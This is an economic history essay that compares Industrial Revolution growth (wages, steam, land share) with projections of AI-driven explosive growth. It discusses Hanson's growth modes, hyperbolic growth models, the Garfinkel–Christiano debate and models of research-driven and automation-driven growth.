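To calculate labour's share of income, wages have to be measured against the prices of what workers produced, but Allen had only a price index for what they bought. These prices diverged because Britain made and exported cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Using a price index for British output, Crafts finds that labour's share fell from 61 percent in 1770 to 56 percent in 1800, but recovered to 60 percent by 1860. The share of profits rose from 17 to 31 percent between 1770 and 1860, but most of that increase came from landlords' share.

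The population explanation looks stronger, although it does not exclude the other. Allen himself regards population growth as a necessary condition of the pause and adds that capital accumulated slowly. Workers' purchasing power did lag behind output. Between 1770 and 1840 it rose by 27 percent, while output per worker rose by 44 percent. Some trades collapsed, including handloom weaving. Britain had 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850, and their weekly pay fell from a peak of 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830.

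To the extent that population growth caused the pause in wages, the pause came from the Malthusian starting point. Higher incomes do not cause a surge of births in today's rich countries, but AI could still hold wages down by replacing workers.

### Total output and output per head

Population growth also makes the Industrial Revolution look different in different data series. The table gives Crafts's figures for Britain, in percent a year.

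| | 1770–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Labour | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Output per worker | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Real earnings | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.01 |

Total output grew at an increasing rate throughout the ninety years. Output per worker grew more slowly in 1800–30 than in the previous thirty years, so the faster growth in total output came from a faster-growing workforce. Over the ninety years, total output grew by a factor of about 4.5, and output per worker by a factor of only 1.6.

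The factor shares that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate imply that, if capital adjusted to keep its return constant, a 1 percent increase in population in 1760 would have raised total output by 0.3 percent and lowered output per head by 0.7 percent. By 1860, the same increase would have raised total output by 0.55 percent and lowered output per head by 0.45 percent. The loss per head was smaller because land had become less important in production.

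Neither total output nor output per head in the Industrial Revolution is a reliable precedent for AI. Total output rose partly because of a population boom that will probably not recur, so its rise exaggerates how much new techniques alone can accelerate growth. Output per head understates what those techniques did, because the same boom diluted the gains. The two measures should stay much closer together in a modern economy, where population grows slowly and needs little land.

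### The new industries were small

Even without population growth, output per head would have risen slowly, because most of the economy had hardly changed. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3 percent a year in 1800–30, but Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply lowered the estimates of British growth in a series of papers from the early 1980s to 1992. Later work has mostly supported their revisions. The productivity figures in the table come from Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003).

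| Growth, percent a year | Older estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, 1800–30 | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| Productivity, early industrial period | 1.3 (1800–30) | 0.3 (1780–1831) |
| Productivity, mid-nineteenth century | 0.8 | 0.75 (1831–73) |

In the older figures, productivity surged after 1800 and then slowed. The revised figures show productivity growth rising gradually and reaching its full rate only after 1830. They also imply that Britain was already richer in the mid-eighteenth century than people had thought. Its later income is known, so if growth was slower, income must have started higher.

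Average output per worker grew slowly because the industries that were changing most employed few people. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4 percent of British workers. If output per worker had grown by 3 percent a year in those industries and not at all elsewhere, the average across all workers would have grown by only about 0.4 percent a year. Agriculture and most services apart from transport had changed little, and most industrial workers were still in traditional trades.

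The poverty of the Malthusian economy contributed to the delay. Hansen and Prescott use a price index for labourers and craftsmen before 1800 that gives food a weight of 80 percent, and people who spend that much on food cannot buy much cloth or ironware. Exports eased this problem for British manufacturers. But a small sector would add little to overall growth even in a rich economy, so the delay caused by a sector's small size also applies to AI.

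### Steam took eighty years to matter

Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Britain was slow to adopt it (Crafts 2003). The costs are in the money of the time. The 1760 figure is for the older Newcomen engine in a mine, and the others are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal.

| | 1760 | 1800 | 1830 | 1870 | 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, horsepower | 5,000 | 35,000 | 160,000 | 2,060,000 | 9,659,000 |
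| Water, horsepower | 70,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 | 230,000 | 178,000 |
| Cost of one steam horsepower for a year | £33.5 | £20.4 | £20.4 | £8.0 | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, and in the textile districts it was no cheaper then than in 1800. To estimate what steam added to growth, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by engine owners' share of national income, then added the gain from better engines. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but engine owners received only 0.4 percent of national income, so steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker.

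In the later figures Crafts gives, steam's contribution, including railways, was 0.02 points a year in 1800–30, 0.20 in 1830–50, 0.41 in 1850–70 and 0.31 in 1870–1910. Railways account for most of the increase after 1830. These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as new ways of organising factories around steam, but those were probably small before 1850, when the main advances in textile machinery had come from people working with other sources of power.

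Steam engines improved slowly because nobody properly understood them. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that Watt's engine did with 12.5, a mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine with 5, and an early twentieth-century engine with 2. High pressure needed stronger boilers, which were not economic for textile mills until the 1840s, and the theory of heat did not explain its advantage until after 1850. Until then, many mill owners could do just as well with a water wheel.

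Little of this delay came from the Malthusian feedback. The United States had far more land per person than Britain, and steam did not overtake water there until the 1860s. Eighteenth-century science was weak and metalworking was crude, but a country could have had both problems without any population pressure. Crafts cites estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel which imply that computers, software and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–90, more than steam ever added in Britain. Electricity still took about forty years after the first power stations to have its largest effect on American growth, but that was half as long as Crafts allows for steam. An economy with better science and engineering may therefore adopt a general-purpose technology faster.

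Britain's escape from its dependence on land probably began with coal burned for heat, and steam engines extended it later. Bouscasse and colleagues find the land share falling from the 1770s, when there were hardly any engines, but coal already supplied half the energy of England and Wales in 1700. Even if every engine in 1800 had been as wasteful as Newcomen's and had run for 4,000 hours a year, the engines would have burned only about an eighth of the coal. Most of the rest must have gone into hearths, kilns and furnaces, where it replaced wood. The escape may have begun well before 1770, because Bouscasse and colleagues lacked the data on capital to detect an earlier fall and assumed a constant land share up to that date.

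### Other countries started later

For the world as a whole, the Industrial Revolution took longer still, because countries began at very different times. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke date the start of each country's transition from recent figures on farm employment. In their model, everyone works on the land at first, and once the transition begins, the share of workers in farming shrinks at a constant rate. The starting date is therefore

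start = current year − ln(share in farming) / growth rate of that share

If 10 percent of workers are in farming today and the share falls by 3 percent a year, the transition started about 77 years ago. This method gives start dates of 1812 for the United Kingdom, 1875 for the United States and 1965 for India.

Only 37 percent of British workers were in farming by 1759, so Britain's move out of farming must have begun before 1812, and the dates should not be taken literally. They do seem to mark a change of pace, though. Growth in output per person was higher and rising after 1812 in Britain and after 1875 in the United States, even though Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke did not use output figures to find the dates.

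Malthusian pressure is a poor explanation for why India's transition came 153 years after Britain's. In the same model, a denser population makes the transition happen earlier, other things being equal, and India was densely settled. Hansen and Prescott suggest that institutions and policies kept factory productivity low in some countries, and that this may be why industry began in England and not in China, but they did not test the idea. If they are right, the slow spread was due more to governments and barriers to adoption than to land, and a transition today could meet similar obstacles.

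### Land then and labour now

A recent argument about AI builds on the falling land share. According to this argument, towns and workshops grew between 1600 and 1800, but scarce land held the economy back until coal and steam let producers do without it. Labour is now the input that investors cannot simply produce more of. If AI could replace labour in most work, growth might accelerate as it did when land stopped limiting it.

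The growth accounting of the earlier sections can show how large the effect might be. Suppose that output depends on capital and labour only, and that b is the labour share, the percentage by which output rises when labour alone rises by one percent. If capital grows as fast as output, then

growth of output = growth of productivity / b + growth of labour

When b is 0.6, roughly its level in rich countries, productivity growth of 1 percent a year raises output per worker by about 1.7 percent a year. If b fell in the same proportion as the land share did between 1760 and 1860, it would reach 0.32, and the same productivity growth would raise output per worker by 3.1 percent a year, a large improvement but far from explosive growth. To reach 30 percent a year through a fall in b alone, b would have to drop to about 0.03. Replacing labour could therefore have a modest or an enormous effect on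 growth, and most of the effect comes only when production needs almost no labour.

The calculation leaves out any effect AI might have on productivity growth. It also describes the long-run growth rate, which the economy would reach only after investors had time to build the data centres, machines and power stations that replace workers.

For growth to stop depending on labour, AI services would have to become a large part of the economy, and their whole supply chain, including chip design, chip factories, construction and electricity, would have to need few workers. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland had, so the economy could still need people for work that complements AI, or in sectors such as health care that people spend more on as they get richer.

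Land's share of income fell during the Industrial Revolution, but labour's share has not declined much so far in the 2020s. This is weaker evidence against the parallel than it may seem, because land's decline also started slowly. Rents were 21.8 percent of British income in 1770 and still 19.8 percent in 1790, so an observer in 1790 could easily have missed the change. A fall in labour's share would not necessarily mean a fall in pay. Rents per acre rose by about three quarters in real terms between 1770 and 1860, even as their share of income fell by more than half.

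An earlier sign might come from the AI industry. If the makers of AI services and their suppliers spent a steadily smaller share of their revenue on wages, the industry would be becoming less dependent on labour, even if the national figure did not change. Nobody seems to have seriously estimated this share for the whole supply chain, or how it is changing.

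## Can past accelerations be projected onto an economy that already grows fast?

The comparison between land and labour starts from a mechanism, while other forecasts mostly set mechanisms aside and extend a pattern in how the world economy has sped up over thousands of years. The same history can yield a projection of under 6 percent growth a year or of an economy that doubles every two weeks, depending on the pattern chosen.

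### Hanson's growth modes

The two-week figure comes from Robin Hanson's growth modes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) tried to reproduce 54 estimates of world product, spanning two million years, with a few periods of steady growth. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad DeLong. He derived the early ones from population figures by assuming a simple link between a poor society's income per head and its population growth, so the prehistoric estimates reflect little more than population size.

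Hanson revised the paper several times. These are the modes in the revision of May 2000:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed relative to the previous mode | Transition parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | 0.094 |

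Hanson counts the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. Each later mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before it. If the next jump in growth rate matches one of the three past jumps, the next doubling time will be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

How precise this is depends on the model, though Hanson called it "remarkably precise". The May 2000 revision also fits a plain sum of four exponential curves to the same data, with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the other model. The sum of exponentials splits the move to modern growth into two smaller steps, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. It projects a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years when announcing the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. By December 2000, Hanson (2000)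 weakly suggested a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

The transition parameter describes how one mode gives way to another. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, then

world product = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs simply add up. When a is very large, the economy follows whichever mode is larger and switches abruptly, and when a is close to zero the switch is very slow. Differentiating the logarithm shows that growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates:

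growth = s × growth of y + (1 − s) × growth of x, where s = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

In the shift to farming, where a is 2.4, the weight s of the new mode rises from 10 to 90 percent within 2.6 of that mode's doubling times. In the shift to industry, where a is 0.094, the same rise takes 68 doubling times. Hanson therefore calls the first shift sharp and the second gradual. He suggests that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. In calendar time, however, the shift to farming took about 2,400 years, while the shift to industry takes about 430. If the next mode doubled every 2.3 weeks, even a shift as gradual as the one to industry would take only three years.

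The fitted curve is heading toward growth of 11.6 percent a year, which would double the world economy every 6.3 years. The world economy has never grown that fast. In 2000, Hanson put the actual doubling time at roughly 15 years and attributed the gap to a slow transition that would not reach its halfway point until 2020. By the formula above, growth in 2020 should have been about 5.7 percent and still rising. Actual growth is about 3 percent, well below the curve, so a new fit would probably find a slower industrial mode.

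Today's economy doubles in about 24 years. Speeding that up by the same multiple, 7.2 halvings, gives a doubling time of about 8.5 weeks. But this mixes two estimates of the industrial doubling time, because the multiple was calculated using 6.3 years. If the industrial economy doubles every 24 years, it grows only 38 times as fast as the farming economy did, and another 38-fold jump gives a doubling time of 33 weeks.

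Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from the data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in world product over the twentieth century, and the actual rise was 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he prefers, forecast only a 22-fold rise, because in it the industrial mode did not become dominant until about 2060. He concluded that the growth rates are more reliable than the dates. The three-mode model gives dates from 1976 to 2120 for the arrival of the next mode, depending on which past mode one compares and how one counts its doublings.

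### Multiplying growth or adding to it

A simpler projection needs only two growth rates, one from before the Industrial Revolution and one from after it. The best available check on these rates is a list of doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who based the list on DeLong's series. The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times.

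| World output finished doubling in | Years it took | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12 |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35 |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7 |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7 |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7 |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5 |

The next doubling took more than 20 years. Growth was about 0.1 percent in the fifteen centuries before 1570. A rate of 0.5 percent lies between the rates of the doublings just before and just after 1765, when growth was already rising. Suppose growth then rose to 2.8 percent and the next acceleration starts from 3 percent.

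| Rule | Projected growth or increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Same added points, counted from 0.5 percent (2.3 points) | 5.3 percent a year | 13 years |
| Same added points, counted from 0.1 percent (2.7 points) | 5.7 percent a year | 12.5 years |
| Same multiple, counted from 0.5 percent (5.6 times) | 17 percent a year | 4.5 years |
| Same multiple, counted from 0.1 percent (28 times) | 84 percent a year | 14 months |
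| Hanson's method, with industry doubling every 24 years | output triples in a year | 33 weeks |
| Hanson's multiple, applied to 24 years | 70-fold in a year | 8.5 weeks |
| Hanson's multiple, applied to 6.3 years | 7 million-fold in a year | 2.3 weeks |

Projecting with the multiple is much more sensitive to errors in the old growth rate than projecting with the added points. The multiple is the modern rate divided by the old one, so a fivefold error in the old rate becomes a fivefold error in the projection. The added points are the modern rate minus the old one, and the old rate was so small that it hardly matters whether it was 0.1 or 0.5 percent. The most dramatic projections, which use the multiple, therefore depend most on the old rate, the least certain number in the series.

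Addition gives stable results because the old growth rate was close to zero, but no one has shown that accelerations add a fixed number of percentage points. DeLong's series gives multiplication some support, since the growth rate roughly doubled several times in a row as the economy got larger. But the rate has not risen since 1975, and the two or three accelerations in history are too few to establish any rule about their size.

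### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Both rules assume that growth in percent is the right thing to compare across centuries. For productivity, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that it is not. Economists usually assume that productivity rises by a roughly constant percentage, which makes each year's gain larger than the last. Jones and colleagues tested this against the possibility that it rises by a constant amount. If A is this year's productivity, the two models are

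constant percentage: next year's productivity = A × (1 + g)

constant amount: next year's productivity = A + b

Both models also include random shocks and let the trend, g or b, drift over time. Jones and colleagues used American data from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942–46. At each date, they estimated each model's current trend from the data up to then and used it to forecast productivity ten years ahead. They scored each model by the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome.

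The analysis began with a 90 percent probability on the constant-percentage model. The data up to 1960 could not separate the two models, partly because growth before the First World War was so slow that their forecasts hardly differed. From the 1970s, the evidence shifted toward the model of growth by constant amounts, and by 2022 its probability was close to 100 percent. Re-estimating the models with only the data available at each date gave the same result, as did allowing the trends to change abruptly.

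If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 every year. That was 2.5 percent in 1947, but by 2007 productivity stood at 2.5 and the same gain was only 1 percent. On this view, the slowdown in productivity growth is to be expected, because the yearly gain stays constant while the level rises.

Jones and colleagues also compared the models in 23 countries, nearly all rich, using data from 1950 to 2022. The constant-amount model did better in almost all of them, and the constant-percentage model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger. Ireland was the notable exception, but its GDP is a poor measure of what the Irish earn. Productivity in Korea and Taiwan also rose in nearly straight lines, even during their "miracle" decades. The result for China was ambiguous because growth there changed abruptly around 1980.

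The yearly gain can change, though. American productivity grew by about 0.02 a year before the 1930s and about 0.07 a year by 1950, in units of its 1890 level. Jones and colleagues link this break to the large-scale use of several new technologies. Neither model could have predicted the break. Such breaks must have happened, since a straight line drawn backward from 1947 at 0.025 a year would put American productivity at zero in 1907.

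If productivity grows by constant amounts, its percentage growth slows as its level rises. American productivity is now nearly three times its 1947 level, so an invention that adds as much as one did then produces about a third of the percentage growth. Another break like that of the 1930s would raise growth, but how much depends on whether it multiplies the yearly gain or adds a fixed amount to it. The 1930s break made the yearly gain 3.5 times as large. Repeating that multiple from today's level would raise productivity growth from about 0.9 percent a year to 3 percent, while repeating the absolute increase would raise it only to 1.5 percent. Projecting the same absolute increase is therefore more cautious than adding percentage points, which had looked like the cautious rule.

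We can infer little from this evidence about an economy with a new source of research or labour. It mostly covers the decades since 1950, a period without a new industrial revolution, and Jones and colleagues claim only that growth by constant amounts is a useful approximation. Their test rejects growth by a constant percentage but could not reject a curve that bends upward more gently. The evidence is a good reason to doubt that ordinary progress will speed up by itself, but it cannot be used to rule out a break or predict the size of one.

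### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

Hyperbolic growth is a rule for projecting growth that has a mechanism behind it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two assumptions. The first is that a larger population improves technology faster, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use the same idea at once. The second is that in a Malthusian economy, technology determines how many people the land can feed.

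Population then grows at the rate that keeps wages constant, which is productivity growth divided by the land share a. If productivity growth is proportional to the number of people N, with a factor δ, this gives

growth of population = (δ/a) × N

Kremer found that over most of history, a population twice as large grew twice as fast in percentage terms. He also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth.

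The population figures in DeLong (1998) roughly fit this proportionality from the year 1 onward. World population grew by 0.04 percent a year between the years 1 and 1000 and by about 1.8 percent a year between 1950 and 1998, a fortyfold increase. Over the same span, the growth rate divided by the average population of each period varied only between 0.2 and 0.55 percent per billion people. Between 10,000 BC and 1000 BC, however, this ratio was about 2, so early populations grew several times faster than Kremer's rule implies. Either the growth rate rises less than proportionally with population, or the prehistoric figures are wrong.

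A more general equation lets the data decide how strongly growth depends on size. If y is world output, then

growth of y = s × y^B

When B is zero, growth is constant. When B is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. Any positive B makes output infinite at a definite date. Solving the equation gives the time left:

years until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population data and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 percent a year.

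Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the method statistically more careful by adding random shocks at every moment, much as financial models do for share prices. The model therefore yields a range of possible histories, including some in which a plague or a bad climate delays progress by centuries. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. Most of the historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. In the model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that this never happens is practically zero.

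Roodman does not believe that output can be infinite. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either accelerate greatly, most plausibly through AI, or collapse as it uses up something essential. He also argues that standard growth models produce steady growth only when economists assume it, for instance by having technology improve at a fixed rate. When technology, capital and population all respond to output, growth almost never stays constant. On this view, America's steady growth, which has averaged 1.7 percent a year per person since 1820, is harder to explain than acceleration.

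Recent data, however, are a serious problem for the projection. By the formula above, with B at 0.55, an economy that was 28 years from infinity in 2019 should have been growing by 6.7 percent a year. In Roodman's own series, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by 3.7 percent a year. World product has doubled twice since the mid-1970s, which should have roughly doubled its growth rate, but the rate fell. With his value of B and today's 3 percent growth, infinity is about 60 years away instead of 28.

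A very close fit to past growth does not make a projection much more reliable either. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a simple hyperbola accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in world output from year 1 to 1973. The huge values of the twentieth century dominate that statistic, so the curve could fit most of the earlier history badly and still score well. The fit also ends in 1973, around when growth stopped accelerating. From the year 0 to 1975, each doubling in DeLong's series took on average 45 percent less time than the one before. If this had continued, output would have become infinite around 1993.

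In Kremer's model, growth speeds up because higher output leads to more people, who have more ideas. Richer families now have fewer children, so this loop no longer works, which may explain why the acceleration stopped. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, makes this point in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the growth models he finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, and even steady growth requires a growing population. Such models can explain both the acceleration before 1880 and its absence since.

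### Was the Industrial Revolution a break?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) questions whether the earlier acceleration was hyperbolic. He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single phase transition, in which the forces governing growth changed, explains the evidence at least as well.

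Much of Garfinkel's case concerns the data. As far as he could trace them, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the equation with B to population data only up to 1700, B came out between −0.2 and 0.5, so the data were as compatible with steady growth as with acceleration. He also looked at archaeological population estimates, some of them based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. The better estimates were weak evidence against hyperbolic growth, but he gives about a one-in-three chance that they cannot distinguish the two views at all.

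Raising one of DeLong's population estimates by 50% would reverse the conclusion that growth sped up. He gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. If population had grown as fast in the ten thousand years before the year 1 as it did between the years 1 and 1500, it would have multiplied 450-fold. It multiplied only about 42-fold, so growth apparently sped up. But if there were really 255 million people in the year 1, the later growth rate would imply a 30-fold increase over the earlier period, while the actual increase would be 64-fold, so growth would have slowed down.

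In reply to Garfinkel, Christiano largely accepted that the figures for the year 1 are too poor to show acceleration between the first farmers and 1500. But in his view this removes only one piece of evidence, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and was clearly faster after farming began than before. He also argued that a model with three separate growth modes should fit better than a hyperbola even if it is false, because it has many more adjustable numbers. In Hanson's comparison, the three-mode model had an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, but it had eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

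They also disagree about what a break would have consisted of. Garfinkel lists seven ways in which farming societies differed from industrial ones. For example, most people worked on the land, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, and organised research played almost no part in growth. Christiano objects that a long list makes a break less likely. If seven things affect growth and each changes at a different time, growth should rise gradually, so anyone who argues for a break has to explain why they all changed together.

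Garfinkel answers that they did change within a few centuries and probably triggered each other. In Robert Allen's account, for example, trade had raised British wages, which made machines worth inventing, and the machines then made further invention profitable. Garfinkel concedes that coal cannot explain the rise in world growth between 1500 and 1800, which probably owed a lot to wider trade and to American crops such as maize and potatoes.

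Differences between countries support Garfinkel's view more clearly. If growth depended mainly on the number of people sharing ideas, China should have industrialised before Britain, which had a small fraction of its population. Garfinkel points out that growth rates today also differ enormously between countries for reasons unrelated to size, and that growth can surge once a country removes an obstacle such as bad government. Kremer's model can still describe the world as a whole, because ideas cross borders, but it cannot explain why the acceleration began where it did.

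Neither side claims to have settled the question. Garfinkel considers the two accounts about equally plausible and describes the state of knowledge as ignorance. Christiano does not trust the dates from Roodman's model and summarises the lesson of history as "maybe, maybe not". Charles Jones combines the two accounts in *Growth Over the Very Long Run*, which models a loop between population and ideas but gives a large role to institutions that let inventors profit from their work. The data provide only weak evidence for or against a smooth hyperbola over ten thousand years. The slowdown since the 1970s is much better documented, and it counts against projecting the curve forward without some reason to expect the loop to start again.

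### Starting from 3 percent

Under hyperbolic growth with B at 0.55, an economy growing at 0.1 percent a year would reach infinite output in about 1,800 years, and one growing at 3 percent would reach it in about 60. In this model, today's economy is further along the same process that produced the Industrial Revolution. It would reach explosive growth, at 30 percent a year, after about 55 years without needing a sudden jump, and output would have to grow more than fiftyfold on the way. Because the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, a past acceleration cannot be projected directly, either as a multiple of the growth rate or as percentage points added to it.

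All this requires the loop to work again. Ideas would have to come from something the economy can produce more of as it grows, as it once produced more people. AI could be that source if it can replace human labour, including in research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that growth models based on ideas generally predict hyperbolic growth in that case.

If the acceleration was instead a phase transition, it came from overcoming a barrier to growth, whether that was dependence on land, a lack of cheap energy or the absence of organised research. The leading economies overcame that barrier in the nineteenth century and cannot overcome it again. In Hansen and Prescott's model, for instance, the economy switches from farms to factories once, and nothing would make growth jump again. The rise from 0.1 to 2.8 percent then measures how much the old barrier limited growth, not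 how much a different barrier limits it today.

Cold Takes argues that the case for taking explosive growth seriously is only a little weaker if history is a series of separate growth modes, because such a history also makes another, faster mode conceivable. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that 3 percent growth must last forever. Christiano similarly thinks that every doubling of output brings some chance of acceleration. But the claim that output will come to double in weeks is much stronger, because it also requires the next jump to be as large as the earlier ones. If the earlier acceleration was a phase transition, there is no reason to expect this. Anyone who predicts a new acceleration has to name the barrier that AI would remove, and then estimate how fast the economy could grow before it reached the next one.

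## What keeps modern growth near two percent, and what could raise it?

The main barrier to faster growth in rich economies is probably that new ideas are getting harder to find. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, shows that income per person in the United States has grown by 2.0 percent a year since 1880, which doubles it every 35 years. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all spread during that time, and research increased greatly, but none of these changed the growth rate for long. This steadiness applies to income per person over long periods, while productivity growth has slowed since the 1940s.

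### Why more research has not sped up growth

Economists usually explain this with an equation for how research raises productivity:

growth of productivity = c × R^λ / A^φ

R is research effort, A is the level of productivity and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as productivity rises. Growth stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, which means that

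growth of productivity = (λ/φ) × growth of research effort

In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, including Jones, estimated that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the American economy. This implies that a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by about a third of a percent. The estimate matters a great deal in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu at the research group Epoch AI.

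Suppose output per worker grows by 2 percent a year. With a labour share of 0.6, this requires productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year, because capital grows along with output and supplies the rest. To sustain this, research effort has to grow by 3.75 percent a year (1.2 / 0.32), which means doubling every 19 years and rising about 40-fold in a century.

If λ is 1 and research effort stopped growing, productivity growth would halve in 27 years and fall to 0.25 percent within a century. A one-off doubling of research effort would double productivity growth at first, but the effect would fade, leaving productivity only 25 percent higher than otherwise (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25).

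The loop between population and ideas broke around 1900, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Research effort kept growing, partly because populations were still rising and partly because a larger share of workers took up research, but that share cannot rise forever. If research effort grew only as fast as a population growing by 1 percent a year, productivity would eventually grow by 0.32 percent a year and output per worker by about 0.5 percent. With a constant population, both growth rates would fall toward zero.

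Growth could therefore fall below two percent. Jones describes a view he calls pessimistic but possible, in which electricity, computers and other great inventions kept growth from slowing, and AI will only do the same for a while longer. On this view, AI could be as important as electricity without visibly changing the growth rate.

The standard account better explains why growth has not sped up than why it settled near 2 percent. The 2 percent rate depends on research effort having grown at a fairly constant rate for over a century, which the model assumes without explaining. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that institutions may matter more than the number of researchers, in which case adding researchers, human or artificial, would raise growth less.

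### When growth can feed on itself

If AI could do most of the work that people do, an economy could build workers the way it builds machines, and the loop between output and ideas could start again. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

output = A × K^β

Here K covers everything the economy can produce more of, including AI workers, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by one percent. The economy invests part of its output in K and part in research.

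Suppose output rises by 1 percent. If investment takes a constant share of output, then K and research effort both end up 1 percent larger. The increase in K raises output by β percent, and the extra research eventually raises it by another 0.32 percent. The original rise therefore leads to a further rise that is larger than itself if

β + λ/φ > 1

With Bloom's estimate, growth is hyperbolic only if β is above 0.68, so that β plus 0.32 exceeds 1. In today's economy, K consists only of capital and β is about 0.4. The sum is 0.72, so each round of growth is smaller than the last. If AI could replace all labour, β would be close to 1, because a second set of factories staffed by identical AI workers should produce as much as the first. The sum would then be about 1.32 and growth would be hyperbolic. The condition would still hold if nearly a third of production depended on things that nobody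 can multiply, such as land or minerals.

The same test also applies to the Malthusian economy, where population also responded to income. With the English land share of 0.54 in 1760, β was 0.46 and the sum was 0.78. With the land share of 0.29 in 1860, the sum was 1.03. Both sums use a return to research taken from modern America, and ideas may have been much easier to find in 1760, so the sums cannot be used to date the start of an acceleration. But they suggest that an economy that hardly depends on land is a better starting point for this kind of feedback than a Malthusian one.

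Even when the condition is met, growth accelerates slowly. With β and λ both equal to 1, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.24 (0.32 / 1.32), so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only 18 percent. An economy that met the condition while growing at 3 percent a year would take about 125 years to reach 30 percent, and by then its output would be more than 10,000 times larger.

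In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter version that requires world output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in a year, which excludes recoveries from disasters. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100.

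Their argument for such fast growth doesn't need any new ideas. In a second model, productivity is constant and the economy simply builds AI workers and the capital they use. If s is the share of output that the economy invests, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The cost covers the computing hardware and electricity needed to do the work of one average person. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it at $15,000 by dividing a guess at how much computation a human brain does in a year by how much computation a dollar buys. At that cost, investing 20 percent of output is enough. At $30,000, growth would be about 19 percent, before subtracting worn-out equipment.

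The $15,000 figure assumes that AI software uses computation as efficiently as the brain, and nobody knows whether that is possible for all kinds of work. The model also assumes that AI can do everything workers do. Models in which some work still needs people give very different results.

### If half of all tasks became nearly free

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the standard version of the bottleneck argument. They treated production as a long list of necessary tasks that machines take over one by one. Explosive growth is possible in their model if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but a few tasks that machines cannot do may be enough to hold growth down.

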